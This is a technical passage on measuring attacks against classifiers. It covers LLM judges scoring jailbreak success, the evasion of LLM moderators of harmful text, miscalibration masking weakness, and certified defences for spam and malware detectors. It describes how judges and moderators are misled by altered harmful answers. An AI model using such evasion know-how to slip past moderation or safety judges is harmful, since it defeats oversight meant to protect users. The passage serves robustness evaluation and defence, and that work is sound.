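The unreliable judge's rate is correct only because its errors cancel out. It rejects 18 harmful messages and accepts 18 harmless ones, so using its verdicts to pick training examples for a better filter would produce many wrong labels.

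If an evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, the distortion can be undone. Let $\pi$ be the true share of harmful messages among those that passed, and $q$ the share that the judge calls harmful. The judge accepts a fraction $s$ of the harmful messages and a fraction $1-t$ of the harmless ones, so

$$q = s\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

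The strict judge accepts 57 of 120 messages, so $q = 0.475$ and

$$\pi = \frac{0.475 + 0.9 - 1}{0.6 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.375}{0.5} = 0.75.$$

Three quarters of 120 is 90, which restores the valid success rate of 45%.

The correction magnifies errors in $q$ when the judge is poor. For the unreliable judge, the denominator is only 0.2, so an error of five percentage points in $q$ becomes an error of 25 points in $\pi$. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is no better than guessing, and the formula is undefined because the denominator is zero.

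The evaluator should also measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the versions that passed the classifier, because a judge that does well on ordinary spam may do badly on messages that have already evaded another model. To do this, the evaluator should have people label a random sample of those versions and compare the judge's labels with theirs. The interval should widen to reflect the uncertainty in both sensitivity and specificity.

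### Four judges and the same 596 answers

Gao's results show how much real judges can differ. The four judges assessed the same 596 chatbot answers, each already labelled by three people. One judge is a classifier trained for this task as part of HarmBench, a collection of harmful test requests. The other three are small general-purpose language models given a short description of the task. Gao's figures imply that people found 270 of the answers (45.3%) harmful. The last two columns are calculated from the same figures. Precision is the share of answers a judge labelled harmful that people also labelled harmful.

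| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Answers called harmful | That share multiplied by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

If the 596 answers had come from one jailbreak, its success rate would have been 53% according to one judge and 3% according to another. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, and larger models may well do better, so the results in the table may not apply to every language model used as a judge.

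Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, and notes that this doesn't help with judges that miss much of the harm. The product counts only harmful answers that the judge found, so it sets a floor under the true rate. For Phi-3.5-mini it makes the estimate worse, lowering it from 36.2% to 29.4% when the true figure is 45.3%. Dividing the product by the sensitivity recovers the missing answers. So does the formula with sensitivity and specificity, which gives 45.3% for the HarmBench classifier with its specificity of about 84%. (Both have to succeed here, because the error rates come from the same 596 answers.)

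Another disadvantage of precision is that it depends on how common harmful answers are. If only 10% of the answers had been harmful, the HarmBench classifier's precision would have been about 40% with the same sensitivity and specificity. So an evaluator can't apply the 83.5% from this study to a jailbreak that rarely works.

The judges were also easy to mislead. Gao altered answers that the general-purpose models had correctly labelled harmful, and at least one alteration changed the verdict on 57% to 100% of them, depending on the model. Two of these rates come from samples of 47 and 16 answers. The HarmBench classifier's verdict changed on 3.4%, but an attack that used the classifier's internals succeeded on 21 of 30 answers. A developer who relied on such a judge could believe that a defence had worked when it had only changed the style of the harmful answers.

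### The human check in EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as moderators of harmful Chinese text. A rewritten text counted as a success if the moderator passed it and an automatic judge gave it a score of at least 0.5 for keeping the harmful intent. Reported success rates ranged from 73.0% to 92.5%. To check the automatic score, two annotators and a supervisor labelled 438 rewritten texts that the moderators had passed.

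| Automatic score | People found it harmful | People found it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 | 166 |
| Total | 356 | 82 | 438 |

The score's precision is 83.8% (228 of 272) and its recall is 64.0% (228 of 356). It agrees with people on 60.7% of the texts, while a judge that always answered "harmful" would agree on 81.3%. Jian and colleagues report this comparison and conclude that the score can't replace human judgement.

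The counts in the table don't match the description of the sample. Jian and colleagues write that they drew 20 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring texts for each of the 13 moderators, or 260 of each, and then kept only those that had passed. At most 260 texts could therefore have a high score, but the table lists 272. Either the description or the table contains an error, and if it is the table, the percentages may also be wrong.

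If the table is right, the score hardly separates harmful texts from harmless ones. People found harm in 83.8% of the texts with high scores and in 77.1% of those with low scores. With samples of this size, a difference of under seven points could be due to chance. The score's specificity is 46%, so the denominator of the correction formula would be about 0.1.

Jian and colleagues interpret their success rates as a conservative lower bound because, in a sample of texts, the score missed 128 harmful ones and wrongly accepted only 44 harmless ones. But they deliberately chose equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring texts for that sample. Most texts in the full results passed with a high score, so wrongly accepted texts are much more common there than in the sample.

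A short calculation shows when the lower bound fails. Let $R$ be the reported success rate, and let $B$ be the share of all rewritten texts that passed with a low score. If people would find harm as often as they did in the sample, the true success rate is

$$0.838R + 0.771B.$$

Since $R$ and $B$ can't add up to more than 1, the true rate is at most $0.838R + 0.771(1-R)$. This is below $R$ when $R$ is above about 83%, and nine of the 13 moderators had a reported success rate above that level. The language model GLM 5.1 had a reported rate of 88.8%, but its true rate would be between about 74% (88.8% multiplied by the precision) and 83%. By this estimate, the moderators are still easy to evade, but the published figure is probably too high for most of them. The estimate assumes that the pooled human labels apply equally to every moderator, and the published counts aren't enough to confirm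 this.

### How well a judge can agree with people

A language model can also judge whether an altered text is equivalent to the original. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, had programs alter questions about a document until a model gave an answer that the document didn't support. These rewordings need the same check as those in misuse tests, although the study isn't about misuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, judged whether each new question was equivalent to the original, and two people did the same for 150 examples.

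The judge agreed with the two annotators with kappas of 0.680 and 0.639, and the annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.634. By this measure, the judge is about as good as a second person. However, the annotators often disagreed about equivalence, and no judge can agree closely with two people who disagree. A more detailed definition of equivalence might therefore help more than a better model.

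The two annotators also rejected some of the questions that the judge had called equivalent, one about 19% of them and the other about 11%. One published example suggests why. The original question asked for "the total number of shares of common stock" on a certain date, and the altered version asked for "the total number per share of common stock". The model replied that it was unable to answer. The study presents this as a successful attack, but the altered phrase has no ordinary meaning, so the reply was reasonable.

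Even an imperfect check can greatly lower the measured success rate. In a side experiment with two small models, a program that replaced words in the questions had a raw success rate of 80–100%. After the judge removed questions that were no longer equivalent to the originals, the rate fell to 0–20%. The fractions suggest that each result comes from only 12 to 15 questions, enough to show the drop but too few to rank the settings Sharma and colleagues compared.

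### When a failed attack looks like robustness

A low attack success rate may only mean that the search was poor. In the same study, a program that replaced single words never succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on questions about financial documents. Another program, which had language models propose whole rewordings, succeeded on 34% of the questions that Llama had originally answered correctly. An evaluator with only the first program would have reported perfect robustness. Similarly, only a longer MOEVA search could beat the botnet classifier.

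A less obvious cause is confidence scores that mislead the search. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, for example 90% of the time when the score is 0.9. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that very poor calibration can make a classifier seem much more robust than it is.

Most neural classifiers first compute a number $l_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and then convert the logits into probabilities:

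$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Lowering it pushes the largest probability towards 1, and raising it brings all the probabilities closer together. Neither changes which class has the highest probability, so the classifier's decisions stay the same.

Suppose the logit for "spam" is 3 higher than the logit for "not spam", and deleting one word reduces the difference to 2. At a temperature of 1, the score for "spam" falls from 0.953 to 0.881, so an attack program can detect that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.05, the differences become 60 and 40, and both scores are so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary precision stores them as exactly 1. A program such as TextFooler, which ranks words by how much their removal lowers the score, can no longer rank them. It therefore can't find the messages that would fool the classifier,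 although those messages still exist.

Raina and colleagues tested this on a film review classifier with about 89% accuracy on unaltered text. The table shows its accuracy after a TextFooler attack.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – |
| Same classifier, with confidence pushed close to 1 | 54.4% | 17.8% |
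| A training method meant to increase robustness | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The second version makes exactly the same decisions as the first, so it can't be any more robust. The third is more worrying because its overconfidence was an unintended side effect of a step in the training method. A developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would have believed that robustness had tripled.

An evaluator with access to the logits can recalibrate the scores by choosing the temperature at which the probabilities best fit a set of ordinary labelled texts. The attack then searches with the rescaled scores, and the evaluator tests the resulting texts on the original classifier. Classifiers with too little confidence can also mislead a search, and for those Raina and colleagues got better results by choosing the temperature that made a trial attack most successful.

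An outside evaluator who sees only rounded scores can't undo the scaling this way. The evaluator can instead submit altered texts that fooled a similar classifier, though Raina and colleagues found that this exposed only part of the false robustness. The evaluator can also run a search that uses only the classifier's decisions, which the temperature doesn't affect.

Other checks apply to any failed attack. The evaluator can run the same program against a classifier that others have already evaded, to confirm that the program works. Plotting successes against queries shows whether the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out. If the attack failed on all 50 independent seeds, the 95% upper confidence limit for its success rate is still about 6%, and that limit applies only to this attack with this budget.

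Some improvements remain after recalibration. Raina and colleagues also trained the film review classifier at a very high temperature, which forces it to separate the logits of the two classes more widely. After recalibration, its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a similar classifier trained at the normal temperature. This 8-point gain is real, but much smaller than the apparent gain from overconfidence.

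## What tests with unrealistic changes can show

Even a thorough search can mislead an evaluator if it includes edits that no attacker could use or leaves out edits that attackers routinely make.

### Comparing the test's changes with the attacker's

For a seed input $x$, let $A(x)$ be the set of altered versions that an attacker could submit in practice and that would still be harmful and deliver the payload. Let $B(x)$ be the set of altered versions that the test allows.

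| How the sets compare | If the classifier passes something in $B(x)$ | If a proof shows that it blocks everything in $B(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same | The attacker has an evasion | The attacker has none |
| $B(x)$ contains all of $A(x)$ and more | The attacker may have an evasion | The attacker has none |
| $B(x)$ contains only part of $A(x)$ | The attacker has an evasion | The attacker may still have one |
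| Each contains versions that the other lacks | The attacker may have an evasion | The attacker may still have one |

Suppose an exhaustive search of a wide set of changes finds passing versions of 60 out of 100 blocked messages, and a search of a narrow set finds passing versions of 10. An attacker could get between 10 and 60 of the messages through. If the wide search wasn't exhaustive, 60 isn't an upper limit. The wide test also can't show which of two filters is harder to evade, because a second filter that fails on only 40 messages may have more real evasions among them than the first has among its 60.

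Most published text attacks belong in the last row. TextFooler's set of allowed changes can produce "testify the ransom money", which no attacker would want, but excludes rewording a whole sentence. Its success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a spammer could achieve.

### Why run an unrealistic test at all?

The most practical reason to test with unrealistic changes is that they take less time and effort to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured how long several attacks took to produce one example. AIMED, which alters real Windows malware and checks that it still runs, took 45.3 seconds. PGD, which only changes feature values, took 0.002 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 examples would take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds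 with PGD. Realistic attacks also take expert work to design, and attacks on malware detectors need an isolated computer.

An unrealistic change can also show what a classifier relies on. If changing "poorly executed comedy" to "pKorly executed comedy" reverses the classifier's output, the classifier depends on exact spelling far more than a reader does, even if no reviewer would write "pKorly".

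The blogger catherio (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, calls small-change examples a "proof of concept". One such example is enough to show that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on the classifier never making obvious mistakes. A related forum post, *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, points out that mistakes can be found without anyone looking for them. An advertiser who tries thousands of versions of an ad to see which gets the most clicks may end up with one that the filter misses. Because this process chooses among real advertisements, it is a reason to worry about classifier errors but not to test changes that nobody could make.

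The main objection to unrealistic tests is that developers fix what their tests measure. A team might spend months on misspellings that a spelling corrector would remove, while fluent rewordings still get through. The team could then take the improved score as evidence that the filter is ready. Unrealistic tests can also make a useful defence look worthless. If a test leaves out the account checks and query limits around a classifier, the classifier has to be almost perfect by itself to do well.

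### Training against unrealistic examples

Unrealistic examples that are easy to generate would be useful if training on them protected a classifier against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on text, botnet traffic and malware. For each task, they trained one version of the classifier on examples from an unrealistic attack and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack, then tested both against realistic attacks. The table shows the percentage of altered items that each version classified correctly.

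| Task | Final attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
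| Malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the unrealistic examples came from DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and the realistic ones came from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. Misspellings helped, but less than synonyms did. When TextFooler was also the final attack, the gap on offensive tweets grew to 24 percentage points (19.2% against 43.2%). Generating four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap.

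The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are questionable in the text experiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues call synonym attacks realistic on the basis of four constraints from Morris and colleagues, who found that TextFooler's output often violates them. The case against DeepWordBug is that a proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of its successful texts, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. But the Roblox users described earlier also respelled words, and a platform without a spelling corrector would receive such misspellings unchanged. The experiment is better evidence about whether protection carries over from misspellings to synonyms than about realism.

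Botnet traffic gave the opposite result. FENCE, a gradient attack designed to respect the domain constraints, obeyed them in every record it altered, while PGD violated them in every record. Training on either attack's records made the detector catch every record that FENCE altered, and training on PGD's did less damage to ordinary detection. A detector that flagged all traffic would also catch every altered botnet record, so the perfect scores are less impressive on Rbot, where the detector was poor even without an attack. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious item above a random harmless one, was 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

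For malware, PGD training had almost no effect. The team also tried MoEvA2, a search similar to the MOEVA program described earlier. All its altered records obeyed the listed constraints, but training on them lowered the result slightly, to 75.8%. Raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference, so obeying the constraints was not enough to make the examples useful for training.

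Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different results mainly by the direction and size of the changes. They compare directions by cosine similarity, and measure size with a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x^{nn})}.$$

Here $D$ is distance and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered item that the classifier correctly puts in the class the attacker wants. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the item by half its distance to $x^{nn}$. Unrealistic and realistic changes had similar directions for text (0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets measured) and botnet traffic (0.88 to 0.97), but not for malware (0.39). For botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. For text, TextFooler's examples were more spread out despite the similar directions, which may be why misspellings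 gave only partial protection.

The evidence on the direction of the changes is clearer than the evidence on their size. On Neris, FENCE's aggressiveness was four times PGD's (0.49 against 0.12), yet PGD training worked perfectly. For malware, AIMED averaged 42.26 and PGD 0.02, but the table gives MoEvA2 a standard deviation of 629 with a mean of 0.02, which is impossible for a ratio that can't be negative in a sample of this size. If the 629 belongs to AIMED, a few extreme files probably account for its high average. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, so a developer would still need some realistic examples to check whether unrealistic ones help.

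### Proving that no change in a set works

Certified robustness is a proof that no change in a stated set alters the classifier's verdict on a given input. Suppose a message has 20 words and the set allows five choices for each, including the original word. That makes $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, possible texts. Checking them all at a million per second would take about three years.

For a filter that adds up one weight per word, the proof is easy. The lowest possible score is the sum of the lowest weight in each position, so the evaluator needs to check only 100 weights. If the original message scores 90 and no substitution lowers the score by more than 0.5, then no combination can score below 80, which is still above the threshold of 75.

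Neural networks need a more general method. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bound propagation. For each position in the text, this method finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the vectors of the allowed words. It then calculates the lowest and highest values each layer could produce from those ranges, through to the final score.

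The ranges cover every allowed text, but they also cover combinations that no text produces, so a failed proof doesn't show that an evasion exists. Suppose two interchangeable words have the vectors $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, so each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1. The next step adds the coordinates, and the classifier blocks any sum above 0.5. The sum is 1 for both words, so the classifier blocks both, but the calculated range runs from 0 to 2 and the proof fails.

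Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep these ranges narrow. Half of the film reviews in their test had at least $10^{31}$ allowed versions. Against adversarially chosen substitutions, their networks were 75% accurate, compared with 8% for networks trained ordinarily and 35% for networks trained with altered examples added. Their networks were small, however, and according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with a network's depth and become too loose to use for BERT.

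Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly changed copies of a text and combines the results. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a limit for a version that deletes each word with probability $p$. If $r$ edits turn $x$ into $x'$, the share of copies that the classifier assigns to any class changes by at most

$$1 - p^r.$$

The reason is simplest to see when an attacker replaces $r$ words. The procedure deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and the remaining text is then the same for $x$ and $x'$. If the classifier labels 80% of the copies as spam, $p$ is 0.9 and the attacker replaces three words, the share can't fall below $0.80 - (1 - 0.9^3)$, or about 53%, so a majority would still be labelled spam. But the procedure leaves only two words of a 20-word message on average, which may not be enough to recognise spam. With $p = 0.5$, about ten words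 remain, but a single replacement could lower the share from 80% to 30%. The 2022 paper reports a similar drawback for SAFER, which smooths with random synonyms. Its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%.

### What the proof leaves out

Every certificate holds only for its stated set of changes. *S-GBT* (2026) covers replacing words with their nearest neighbours among word embeddings, and *CluCERT* (2025) covers any replacement of up to a certain number of words or word pieces. *AdaptDel* (2025) also allows insertions and deletions, while *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts edits to characters. None of them covers a complete rewording unless its limit is high enough for most of the message to be replaced. Each certificate also applies to only one seed, so it doesn't cover a different advertisement that the spammer writes instead.

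The set can also contain texts whose correct label has changed. Jia and colleagues chose substitutes that were likely to keep the label, but one of their examples replaces "best" with "better", which can weaken the praise in a review. Several such changes together could turn the praise into criticism. The classifier would then be mathematically guaranteed to give the wrong answer, as in Tramèr and colleagues' work on handwritten digits.

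### Malware detectors that are robust by design

A guarantee is more useful if its set follows from what attackers can do. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, put no limit on the size of a change, because malware can change a great deal and still work. They start from a set $M$ of available transformations and write $P \preceq_M P'$ if an attacker can use them to turn program $P$ into $P'$. A detector with score $f$, feature mapping $\varphi$ and threshold $\tau$ is robust if, whenever $P \preceq_M P'$,

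$$f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

An attacker can't lower a classifier's score if no available transformation lowers any feature and raising a feature never lowers the score. Suppose a detector adds 3 points for each suspicious function that a program imports and 1 for each section of its file, and blocks anything that scores 10 or more. Malware with three such functions and two sections scores 11. An attacker who can only add functions and sections can't reduce that score, so the detector will always block the malware. Features that are proportions don't meet the first condition, because adding harmless material lowers the share of everything else.

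Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, and compared them with the several thousand in EMBER, a standard feature set. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples for each model. "Monotonic" means that raising a feature can't lower the score.

| Model | Chosen features: ROC AUC | Chosen features: not evaded | EMBER: ROC AUC | EMBER: not evaded |
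|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

With the guarantee, the boosted trees' ROC AUC was 16 percentage points lower. Making the model monotonic didn't help with EMBER, because attackers can lower many of its features. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest with the chosen features the best compromise, although it has no guarantee and each attack had only 60 seconds to defeat it.

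They also present ERDALT, which uses examples of attacks to learn which combinations of features an attacker can't lower. For instance, if malware can replace one system function with an equivalent one, the count for each function changes but their sum doesn't. ERDALT reached a ROC AUC of 93.0%, and 96% of samples resisted every attack. Its robustness is only empirical, because the 1,033 altered examples may not include everything an attacker can do. Even the certified detector loses its guarantee if the attacker has the source code and can remove imported functions. The method would also be hard to apply to spam, since a spammer can delete or replace almost any word.

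### Whether hardening carries over to new changes

Developers of harmful-text detectors usually have to train on known attacks and hope that the protection extends to new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several defences on tweets containing rumours. The table shows attack success rates against BERT. TFAdjusted is TextFooler with stricter limits, TREPAT rewords text with a language model, and ExplainDrive finds the most influential parts of a text and alters them at several levels.

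| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Training on altered examples | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Averaging over rewordings | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

Training on altered examples helped only a little. The third defence uses a language model to reword each incoming text several times and averages BERT's scores across the versions, so one misleading wording has less influence. It works only if the rewordings keep the harmful meaning, and they may not when a post uses code words the language model doesn't know.

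The full system combines this averaging with five classifiers and training on altered texts. Chai and colleagues trained it on the first three attacks and held out ExplainDrive for testing. The known attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time and the new one 13.2%. Removing the training step lowered accuracy under attack by 3.9 percentage points for the known attacks and 3.6 for the new one, so nearly all of the benefit of training carried over to the new attack.

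However, ExplainDrive is a new program more than a new kind of change, since the training already included changes to characters, words and sentences. Dyrmishi and colleagues' tweet experiment separates the two better. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy by 32 percentage points against TextFooler and by 27 against PWWS, which also swaps synonyms. Training on misspellings raised accuracy against those two programs by only 8 and 10 points respectively. Protection carried over well between programs that made the same kind of change, but much less well from one kind to another. To find out how a filter will cope with new tactics, a developer should leave a whole kind of change, such as sentence rewording, out of training and use it only in the test.

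A defence faces an even easier test when the new examples come from the same attack it was tuned on. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* describes a defence that switches off attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. The researchers used half of the altered texts to identify the most vulnerable head. Switching it off in a RoBERTa classifier raised accuracy on the other half of the altered Wikipedia comments from almost zero to 71.6%, about the same as on the full set, but the same attack had produced both halves. The best defence also depended on the data. Switching off two heads worked better than retraining with altered examples on the Wikipedia comments (73.1% against 59.1%), but worse on machine-written statements about minority groups (29.8% against 58.9%).

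The result on Wikipedia comments is also mostly about false alarms. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked comments were toxic, so at least three quarters of the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa made it flag a harmless comment. Unsurprisingly, switching off heads that respond to toxicity corrects many of those errors. On unaltered comments, switching off two heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic, and by 36.9 points when 90% were. Those two figures imply that the share of toxic comments the classifier caught fell by about 41 percentage points, so a defence that seemed to make it more robust would have let far more abuse through.
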